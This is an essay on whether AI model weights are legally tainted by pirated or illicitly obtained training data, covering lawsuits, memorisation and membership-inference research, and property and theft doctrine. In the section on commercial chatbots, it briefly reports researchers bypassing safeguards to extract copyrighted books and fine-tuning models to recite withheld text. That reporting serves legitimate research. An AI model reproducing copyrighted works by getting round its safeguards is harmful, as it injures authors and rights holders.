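# Whether trained model weights can be legally tainted by illicitly obtained training data

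## What it would mean for a model to be tainted

Artificial intelligence models that write text or make pictures get their abilities from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts a very large collection of data well. Some developers have taken part of that data without any right to it, for instance by downloading books from pirate sites, and they may owe damages or a fine. Courts have settled much less about whether the illegality also passes into the finished model, so that keeping, using, selling or building on it is itself unlawful. Lawyers who think it does call the model "tainted". Taint, in this sense, is a legal burden that attaches to the model itself because of how somebody obtained its training data, and it is separate from the trainer's liability for past acts.

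The best-known dispute, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, led to a settlement that a US federal court gave final approval in July 2026. It requires Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to pay copyright owners $1.5 billion over pirated books. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries and any copies originating from them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The company represented that no part of either library was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially, so the court did not have to decide what should happen to a model trained on those files. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records several appeals against the approval.

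### How training turns text into weights

Judge William Alsup described the early steps in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), an earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from a central library into a training set. They cleaned the copy by removing headers, footers and page numbers, then converted it into tokens, short runs of characters that each get a number from a dictionary. They copied the tokenised text repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that even estimating the number of copies would be impractical.

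Training produces a file of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine what a model does. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which has the structure ax + b and the parameters 2 and 5. Changing the parameters to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. A language model is a far longer function with billions of parameters. These start as random numbers, so the model's first outputs are meaningless. The training program feeds the model some text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats the process with more text.

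During training, the program processes text in batches and computes one small adjustment to the model's weights from each batch. Meta began training its largest Llama 3 model with batches of 4 million tokens, in sequences of 4,096, and later doubled the batch size twice, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At the starting size, a batch holds about a thousand sequences, and a book of 100,000 tokens makes about 25. Developers normally shuffle their data, so those 25 pieces are scattered across training, each in a batch with about a thousand pieces of other text.

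A trained model is a list of numbers, called weights. It contains no folder of documents, and engineers ordinarily cannot point to a group of weights as one book's share. The list is also much too small to hold all the training text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented Swiss model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, or almost 1,900 tokens for every weight. A developer can delete the text and go on using, copying or selling the model, as the Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend points out in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025).

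Models can still retain particular passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. In his ruling, Judge Alsup assumed that each of Anthropic's trained models kept "compressed" copies of the books. The plaintiffs had said so, and he did not need to test the claim to decide that motion.

### How data comes to be illicit

Illicitly obtained data is data acquired in breach of a law or duty. Piracy is the best documented method. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in June 2021, and the company took at least two million more from another pirate library a year later.

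Training data can also be obtained illicitly through deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Cambridge Analytica of falsely telling Facebook users that it collected nothing identifiable, then harvesting their personal information and using it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC also charged WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, with gathering children's information through a weight-loss app without proper consent. Wilf-Townsend recounts both cases. In Europe, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. Austrian authorities found that the credit agency CRIF had none when it computed credit scores from addresses that a marketing firm could pass on only for advertising. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* centres on this case.

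Obtaining or using training data can also breach a contract. According to tianpan.co's *The Dataset License That Retroactively Poisoned Your Fine-Tune* (2026), the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi in late 2025 over a 2021 data licence that had not anticipated training, and the two sides disagree about whether "internal research" covers a model that paying customers use. Website terms may forbid scraping, the automated collection of pages. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that a database owner could enforce such terms even without copyright in the database. The paper also cites a US trade secret case, *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions* (1990), in which the court accepted an injunction as a way to cancel the head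 start that a firm had gained from another's secrets. Neither these two cases nor the Austrian one concerned AI, but a developer could obtain training data in the same ways, or by hacking.

Even machine-generated data can be illicit. Most commercial providers of language models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and some companies were publicly accused of doing so in 2025, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

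The wrong can occur at different stages in these cases. With a pirated book, it is complete on download, before any training starts. Fastcase handed its data over willingly, so any breach lay in what Alexi did with it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same division in the recent copyright cases, where judges have treated the lawfulness of training on a work separately from the lawfulness of acquiring the copy. The trainer may also be unaware of any wrong. *IP's Real Legal Frontier With AI Is Everything Before the Output*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, gives the example of a former employee who posts an employer's secret source code on a public site, where a developer later collects it in good faith. The firm warns that civil liability under US trade secret law does not require intent.

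### Four claims inside one word

Somebody who calls a model tainted may be making any of four claims:

- The trainer is liable for its past acts, such as downloading the books, and must pay damages or a penalty.
- The trainer may not keep, use or sell the model.
- The trainer must hand over what it gained from the model.
- People who later receive the model or build on it are under a burden too, although they did nothing wrong when the data was taken.

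A company can be liable for how it obtained data without the model trained on that data being tainted. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Google paid the fine and kept its recommendation algorithm. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented for this reason, writing that "ill-gotten data" had made the algorithm more valuable and that the fine would not reverse that. The way the algorithm had been trained also placed no legal duty on anyone who dealt with YouTube afterwards. Later that year, in the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC issued its first model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model because of the data used to build it.

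Copyright law also distinguishes having to pay from having to stop. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discussed this in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), in a suit by thirteen authors against Meta. He wrote that if a defendant cannot rely on fair use, the US defence that excuses some copying without permission, it will often have to buy a licence, and will have to stop only if it cannot or will not pay for one. Copyright owners may refuse to sell or ask an impossible price, so developers cannot count on this outcome. Still, training a model unlawfully does not necessarily mean that its owner must switch it off.

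Utsunomiya and colleagues take a harder line. They argue that infringement is complete at the moment of copying, so a developer can no more undo it by later filtering the model's outputs than a thief can undo a theft by returning the goods. This is a sound argument about past liability, but it does not by itself give a reason to treat the weights as unlawful, because the wrong was over before the weights existed. To reach that conclusion, they need two further premises, that the weights are themselves copies of the works and that value taken from the works persists in them, and both are disputed.

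A bar on the model also differs from a recovery of gains, chiefly in size. Ordinary disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up the profits of the wrong. Wilf-Townsend stresses that it requires a causal link to the wrong and must be proportionate to the unjust gain. But the FTC's deletion orders have covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a trace of unlawful data would be enough to require deletion of the whole model.

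In the CRIF case, the Austrian data protection authority reasoned that once the marketing firm had improperly passed on the addresses, no later holder could lawfully process them. On appeal, the Federal Administrative Court abandoned this reasoning and examined each company's own conduct. CRIF lost under both approaches because it had no legal basis of its own. A holder with its own legal basis would lose under the authority's approach but might win under the court's, and the buyer of a finished AI model could easily be in that position. Some scholars want copyright law to move towards the authority's approach. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes that the taint of an infringing model should extend to models "principally derived" from it, including those that start from its weights or train substantially on its outputs.

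Computer scientists also use "tainted" in a sense that doesn't depend on how the developer got the data. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) calls a training method tainted if its models let a user who knows only a work's unprotected ideas reproduce its protected expression. A model trained on purchased books could therefore be tainted in this sense when one trained on pirated books is not.

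### A worked example

An invented case helps show how much the four claims differ. A company trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, of which 30 billion (0.2%) came from a pirate library. That is about 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Training cost $10 million, and the model is worth $100 million. All the figures are made up, but the model's size and the amount of text match those of the smaller Apertus model, whose developers used only openly available data and left out sites that had opted out.

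If the company trains in batches of a thousand sequences and mixes its data evenly, each batch contains, on average, about two sequences from the pirated books. The books therefore affect most of the adjustments to the model's weights, but nearly all of each adjustment comes from other data.

The company could owe more for its past acts alone than the model is worth. The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 a book, which would be $900 million for 300,000 books. Even the statutory minimum for ordinary infringement, $750 a work, would come to $225 million if every book qualified. The company could pay and still keep the model, but a bar on the model would cost it an asset worth $100 million. A recovery of gains might take only $200,000, which is the books' share of the model's value if they contributed in proportion to their tokens. That proportion is a crude guess and probably too low,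 since Meta's staff regarded books as the best training material they could think of, and Judge Alsup found that Anthropic came to value well-written books most highly for its training mixes. The model might have turned out just as well without them, though. If a second company buys the model for $100 million, knowing nothing of the pirate library, a burden that binds later holders would put the whole purchase at risk.

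Most disputes over whether a model is tainted depend on whether the legal rule traces copies, value or benefit, and on whether the model still contains any of what the rule traces.

Under a rule about copies, the company's model is unlawful only if the weights contain the text of one or more of the books in some form. A rule that follows value works like tracing, which courts use to follow stolen money into a car the thief bought with it. Tracing is hard to apply here because the company did not exchange the books for the model and still had every file when training ended. A rule about benefit depends on what the company gained or saved, such as licence fees it never paid, and can apply even if no sentence of any book survives in the weights.

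The relevant evidence therefore depends on the legal rule. Memorisation matters for a rule about copies, while influence is more often what matters for a rule about benefit. Influence here is the difference between this model and the one the company would have got from the same training without the 300,000 books. A model might write better because of the books yet be unable to recite a page of any of them. It might also recite one famous novel in full, even though the other 299,999 books had no measurable effect.

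## What training data leaves behind in the weights

A researcher can test whether a model has memorised a book using only the model and a copy of the book. Measuring the book's influence on the model is much harder, because the researcher has to train a second model without it. Most published evidence therefore concerns memorisation, and the few direct measurements of influence come from small models.

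### Testing for memorised text

In the standard test, the tester takes a passage of 100 tokens, about 75 words, from the work, gives the model the first half, and lets it continue. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

A model has no single fixed continuation, however. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness. The simplest form of the test always picks the most probable token, so it misses text that the model would produce often but not every time. The probabilistic form computes how likely the model is to produce the whole original continuation:

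p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The probability that a model reproduces a fifty-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so it is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. A model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the full passage only about once in 200 tries.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, reproduces one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly in about 14% of tries. A test that checks only the model's most probable continuation for an exact match misses this, because that continuation differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text. Counting that continuation and one other close variant raises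 the probability to 36%. Tests that require an exact match therefore understate how much text a model has memorized.

Extraction of training data became an active concern in 2020 with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, recalls that his team checked 1,800 candidate outputs by hand and confirmed about 600 as verbatim training text. The team stopped looking once it had made its point about privacy, so 600 is not the total, although lawyers have since cited it as though it were. His later work found that larger models memorise more, that repeated text is easier to extract, and that a longer prefix extracts more memorised text.

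### Results for particular books

Copyright claims concern particular works, and an average over a whole training set is weak evidence about any one of them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the probabilistic test on the full text of 200 books, using 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The team started a new passage every ten characters and counted it as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

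Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised most, had retained only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. For individual books, the share ranged from almost none to almost all. The table shows how much of each of two novels lies in passages that a model would continue word for word at least 1% of the time.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
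| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta. The researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to regenerate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words. Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim*, with under 2% extractable even at the 0.1% threshold. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. At that threshold, about 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B and 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

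A low extraction score is weak evidence that a book is absent from a model's weights. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when researchers lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can output a string it never saw, such as the answer to a sum, so producing a text does not in itself prove memorisation. To test for this, Cooper and colleagues also tried books published after the Llama models' training. In one such novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability of even one in a quadrillion, against a threshold of one in a thousand. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for high scores on unusual prose of this length.

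Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them reproducing books, and users cannot see their weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok produced it when simply asked.

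These percentages cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed. They also don't represent books in general, because the researchers mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Even so, most attempts recovered 10% or less. A novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, yielded nothing.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. A refusal does not change the weights. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training could make commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books they normally withhold.

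### How much text fits in a model

A model's size limits how much it can memorise in total. To measure the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits were needed to write down the strings with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorised.

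The total rose as data was added, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar experiment on a different family of models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for stored facts. The random-string models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with billions is a large extrapolation.

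The invented company's model has 8 billion parameters. If each could hold 3.6 bits, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Split evenly, this would give a 100,000-token book 192 bits, enough for 24 letters in an ordinary text file. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the book's share would hold about five letters.

Training does not split the capacity evenly, though. Suppose, using a round number for illustration, that a model needs 3 extra bits per token to store a novel word for word, given what it has already learned about English. The novel then takes 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. All 300,000 books in the pirate library would need 90 billion bits, three times that capacity, so the company's weights cannot contain the whole library. But they could easily hold 300 such novels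 in full, which would use only 0.3% of the capacity.

Repetition largely decides which passages a model memorises. A book that appears once in the training data affects only a few dozen batches. A famous novel recurs in pirated copies, study guides and quotations, and each copy pushes the weights in the same direction again. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines copied widely online. Liu and Mireshghallah likewise found that models from three companies had memorised the same parts of the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90.

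Memorised text did not necessarily come from an illicit copy. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a few well-known quotations that appear in one of the Books3 titles. A memorised chapter is much better evidence of an illicit copy than a memorised quotation, but the developer may have obtained even a chapter from several places, some of them lawful.

### Measuring influence

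Influence compares the model a company has with one it never built. If A is the training program, D the full training data and S the disputed part, then the influence of S on some result is

influence of S = M(A(D)) − M(A(D without S))

where M is whatever the researcher chooses to measure, for instance how well the model predicts a certain text. Training involves chance, so a single pair of models can mislead. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) therefore defines the effect of one document as the difference between two averages, one over many models trained with it and the other over many trained without it. That is affordable only for small models.

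*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive way to compare models trained with and without particular documents. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its OLMo 2 1B model, the training data, and the order in which the model processed it. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.135% of the tokens with 7,814 documents. They chose each document at random from a pair of similar ones. The institute's own model served as the version trained without the added documents.

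A single exposure to a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, compared with its matched partner. The inserted document was the more probable one in 85% of pairs. Among scientific papers, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and after 32 copies each token was about twice as probable as it would have been without them. Later training weakened the effect, and documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial boost by the end. The further training that turned the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

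Adding scientific papers to the training data also made the model better at predicting scientific papers it had never seen. This gain was nearly twice as large as the additional gain from training on the particular paper being predicted. If pirated novels work the same way, much of what they contribute is a general improvement at predicting novels, including those by authors whose books the company never took. That improvement would still be a benefit of the piracy.

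The experiment is a limited guide to legal benefit. OLMo 2 1B is a small model, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text rather than its usefulness or value. A court that wanted to know how much 300,000 books added to a commercial model's price would need a different measure and probably a second training run.

Training-data attribution is meant to estimate how training examples influence a model's outputs without retraining the model. The usual tool, the influence function, uses calculus to approximate how an output would change if a training example counted slightly more or less. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes how researchers check such estimates by retraining models on random subsets of the data and comparing the results with the predictions. For large language models, the estimates are often inaccurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*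 (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting data.

Attribution also estimates how much a document mattered on the assumption that it was in the training set, whereas a suspicious author usually wants to know whether it was there. It might help divide up profits once a developer has disclosed its data, but it has no generally accepted error rate to present in court.

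### Proving that a work was used

When a developer has not disclosed its training data, a text's owner can try membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether the text was in its training set. The simplest method checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Stronger methods compare the model with reference models trained without the text.

Researchers often evaluate these methods by AUC, the probability that a text the model trained on scores higher than one it did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. When a test is used to support an accusation, its false positives matter more than its average performance. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that a test should be judged by how many training texts it catches while wrongly flagging very few others, and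 found that most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

Results on language models have been poor:

- Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models and still stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.
- Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared 18 methods on models with open training data. The best averaged 0.68.
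- Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, used only the models' answers, as most outsiders must, and got about 0.5.

Banaei and colleagues had an otherwise identical model trained without the documents, which no litigant has. Their main test reached 0.767. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, it caught only 3.8% of the used ones. If an investigator ran that test on a pool in which 0.2% of the documents had been used, the same proportion as the pirated text in the worked example, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

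Training is easier to detect when a document is repeated in the data or when evidence from many documents is combined. With eight copies in the training data, the same test caught 79% of the scientific papers, although that estimate rests on only about a hundred pairs. With 13 matched pairs, the chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection was 80%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with thousands of titles may therefore have a case even when a single novelist does not.

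This comparison depends on well-matched texts. The 13 pairs worked because a coin toss before training decided which document went into the training data. An owner testing a model after training has to find comparable texts that the developer did not use, and small differences in date or style can obscure the result. In tests by Shi and colleagues, poorly matched texts moved some methods' scores by as much as 0.42.

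Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests have a fundamental problem, because outsiders cannot measure how often they wrongly indicate that a work was used in training. Measuring this requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the work, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to find out. Comparing a published book with its author's unpublished drafts does not solve the problem, because other people quote and discuss the published book, and a model may learn from those passages even if its developer never copied the book.

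They accept three kinds of proof, two of which the owner must prepare before publication. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the other numbers the site might have used. If the real number ranks among the top thousand of the billion possibilities, the risk of a false accusation is at most one in a million. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in the text itself, work similarly. The third kind of proof, extracting a long passage from the model, needs no preparation.

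Inferring the training set from the weights is less promising. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched public web text for documents that would produce a similar change. On a news classification task, a model trained on those documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for expert data. But the method finds substitutes for the training data, so it cannot show that a developer used any particular work.

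Extraction is therefore the best proof for somebody who planted no marker in their text beforehand, but it works better on famous books. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the examples that membership inference detects and those that can be extracted, so failing one test is little evidence of failing the other. A novelist whose obscure book was pirated by a company and used once in training may get no proof from either test, and would probably have to rely on the company's own records.

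## Stolen goods: can property law reach a model?

Suppose those records show that a developer downloaded 300,000 books from a pirate library and trained a model on them. The simplest argument that the model is tainted compares it to a stolen car, which stays stolen no matter how many times it is resold. The argument works only if the developer stole something, the model is that thing or a legal substitute for it, and a buyer gets no better right to the model than the developer had.

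### How the law treats stolen things

A thief doesn't own what he stole, so he cannot make anyone else its owner. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat*, from the Latin for "nobody gives what he does not have", and versions of it apply in England, the United States and Germany. If a thief sells a stolen violin to a dealer, who sells it to a musician, the original owner can generally recover it from the musician, even if she paid full price and didn't know it was stolen.

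English and American law protect later buyers better when the owner was tricked into selling the goods than when the goods were stolen. The fraudster gets a title that the owner can cancel, and an honest buyer who pays before the owner cancels it keeps the goods. If data were goods, a developer's ownership of the data it bought could therefore depend on how its supplier had obtained it.

Criminal law also applies to people who deal with stolen goods after the theft. In England and Wales, a person commits the offence of handling under section 22 of the Theft Act 1968 if they know or believe that goods are stolen and dishonestly receive them or help someone else keep or sell them. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The musician commits no offence if she suspected nothing, but she may still lose the violin.

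Section 24 of the same Act extends "stolen goods" to some substitutes. If the thief sells the violin for £50,000 and buys a car with the money, the money and the car count as stolen goods, because each represents the violin in the thief's hands. A friend who accepts the car knowing its history is guilty of handling. But the substitute must be the proceeds of a "disposal or realisation" of the stolen goods, such as a sale or a swap. Training is not that kind of exchange, so section 24 fits a model badly, even if a court accepted that the developer had stolen the books.

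### Copying and taking

Under the Theft Act 1968, theft in England requires an intention to permanently deprive the owner of the property. The Act's definition of property includes intangible property, such as copyright. But when somebody downloads a pirated novel, the author still has the copyright, the manuscript and every copy she had before.

The English courts faced a similar problem in *Oxford v Moss* (1979). A student at Liverpool University got hold of the proof of an examination paper. He meant to return it after reading it, so prosecutors could not charge him with stealing the paper and instead charged him with stealing the confidential information on it. The High Court held that such information was not "intangible property" under the Theft Act, so the student had not committed theft.

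The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling and a partner sold bootleg Elvis Presley records without paying the songs' copyright owners. They shipped thousands of albums from Los Angeles to Baltimore and Miami. Prosecutors charged Dowling under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing they were stolen, converted or taken by fraud.

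The Court reversed those convictions six to three. The goods shipped must be "the same" as the goods stolen, and the majority read this to require that someone had first physically taken them. The goods may change form between the theft and the shipment. A lower court, for example, had convicted a defendant who printed counterfeit tickets on stolen blanks. But Dowling had obtained his vinyl lawfully. The majority reasoned that a copyright infringer does not take physical control of the copyright or wholly deprive its owner of its use.

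The majority also pointed out that Congress had written separate, carefully graded criminal penalties for infringement. Dowling still faced those penalties because he never appealed his convictions for copyright infringement. According to *Interstate Transportation Of Stolen Property*, part of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, some prosecutors had charged infringers under the stolen property law before 1985, and the Court rejected their theory in *Dowling*.

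*Dowling* is a serious obstacle to calling a model stolen goods. Each bootleg record in that case contained complete performances of copyrighted songs, yet the Supreme Court held that the records were not stolen. A model that retains a few famous novels and only traces of most other books is harder to classify as stolen.

It also doesn't help if the data was secret. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered secret trading code in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). On his last day as a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its code to a server in Germany. He later downloaded the code at home and took parts of it to Chicago, on a laptop and a flash drive, for meetings with his new employer. A jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

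The appeals court reversed the conviction. Aleynikov had taken nothing tangible from Goldman, and the bank still had its code. Saving the code on a laptop afterwards did not make it a stolen good, because the law requires the thing taken to be a good at the moment of the theft. The judges accepted that proprietary code is usually worth far more than any disk that holds it, but declined to read the statute more broadly to suit the digital age.

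A year later, in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld a conviction. Samarth Agrawal had printed trading code belonging to another bank, Société Générale, on thousands of sheets of paper and carried the first thousand or so home in a backpack. The two men did much the same harm to their employers, but the court treated Agrawal's case differently because he took the code on paper.

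In an older case, *United States v. Bottone* (1966), the defendants had moved photocopies of secret drug-making procedures across state lines. The court treated the photocopies as stolen goods even though the original papers had stayed behind. The judge added that the law would presumably not cover a thief who memorised a secret formula and wrote it down only after crossing the border. Training resembles memorising more than photocopying, except for the few books that a model can reproduce at length. Another appeals court held that payment codes for truck drivers were information rather than goods because they were "simply sequences of digits", a description that could also apply to a file of weights.

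These rulings interpret criminal statutes, which courts read narrowly so that people can know in advance what is a crime. They leave open whether data can be property for other legal purposes, and several other decisions have treated intangible things as property.

### When intangible things count as property

Conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, means dealing with somebody else's property as if it were one's own. Good faith is generally no defence, so if conversion applied to data, a company that unknowingly bought stolen data might be liable too.

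*Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) extended conversion to an internet address. Gary Kremen had registered sex.com. Stephen Cohen sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter, and the registrar transferred the name to him. Cohen fled the country after Kremen won a $65 million judgment against him, so Kremen pursued the registrar. The federal appeals court for the western states held that California law protects an intangible interest against conversion if it meets three conditions:

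- The interest is capable of precise definition.
- Somebody can possess or control it exclusively.
- The claimant has a legitimate claim to that exclusivity.

The domain name met all three, so Network Solutions could be liable for giving it away, even though it had been deceived.

New York's highest court went further in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) and allowed a conversion claim over electronic records. An insurance company had taken back a computer system it leased to one of its agents, and he could no longer access the customer data and personal emails stored on it.

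Kremen lost sex.com to Cohen, and the agent in *Thyroff* lost access to his own files. A novelist whose book is in a training set still has the book and can still sell it. *Kremen* and *Thyroff* show that property need not be physical to be converted, but they give little support to the idea that copying alone is conversion.

The best answer to this point is that copying can destroy exclusivity, which may be most of what the owner had. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), where a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked the contents of forthcoming columns to stock traders. The Court held that the newspaper's right to exclusive use of its confidential information was property under the federal fraud laws, even though the newspaper still had the columns. This reasoning suits trade secrets and unpublished manuscripts, but applies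 much less to a novel on sale in every bookshop. The case also concerned whether the reporter had committed fraud, and the Court did not hold that the leaked information was stolen goods in the hands of later recipients.

The federal Copyright Act can also block American authors who plead conversion. It displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright, and a claim that a developer copied a book without permission usually falls into that group. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenAI relied on this rule against YouTube creators who accused it of scraping their videos. The judge dismissed their claims for unfair competition, unjust enrichment and deceptive practices. The creators had not opposed the dismissal or claimed conversion, so the ruling is only weak evidence of how a contested conversion claim would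 fare.

English law has been stricter about conversion. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited it to tangible things by three votes to two. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has since made it easier for digital things to be property. English lawyers traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical objects, and rights enforceable in court, such as debts. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it is neither.

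Parliament passed the Act mainly with crypto-tokens in mind and left the courts to decide which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, the public body whose work led to the Act, stressed that such a thing should be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it prevents another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because its owner cannot spend it twice, but a text file is not, because a thousand people can use copies of it at once. The Act did not create a new form of theft or extend conversion to copying.

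Germany's Civil Code limits ownership to physical objects, but since 2015 its Criminal Code has contained a separate offence of handling stolen data. A person commits it by acquiring or passing on data that is not generally accessible and that somebody else obtained unlawfully, with the aim of making a gain or harming someone. A developer that knowingly bought a hacked database could be at risk of prosecution. The offence applies less clearly to pirated books, because anyone can download them from a public site. It is also directed at the data the hacker obtained, whereas a model's weights are new numbers created by training.

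### When somebody steals the disk

The argument is strongest when somebody steals a physical object. If a burglar takes a publisher's hard drive of unpublished manuscripts and sells it to an AI company, the drive is stolen goods in every country discussed here. The publisher can demand it back, and the company's staff may be guilty of a crime if they knew it was stolen.

The drive's status as stolen goods does not automatically pass to files the company copies from it, or to a model trained on those files. In England, section 24 would cover the money the burglar received for the drive, but probably not the company's copies, because copying a drive does not dispose of it.

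American law leaves more room for argument. *Bottone* treated photocopies as stolen goods. In *Dowling*, the government argued as a fallback that bootleg Presley albums were "the same" as tapes stolen from a record company's archive, because some of the recordings came from those tapes. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to decide the point, partly because prosecutors had not shown what the tapes were worth or how their value related to that of the albums.

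A prosecutor who tried this with a model would have the same trouble valuing the stolen part, and would also have to persuade a court that billions of weights are "the same" as the manuscripts on the drive. The prosecutor might be able to argue this for a manuscript that the model can recite in full. For the rest, the prosecutor would have to rely on the manuscripts' influence on the weights, but the American cases require identity.

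### Making a new thing from somebody else's materials

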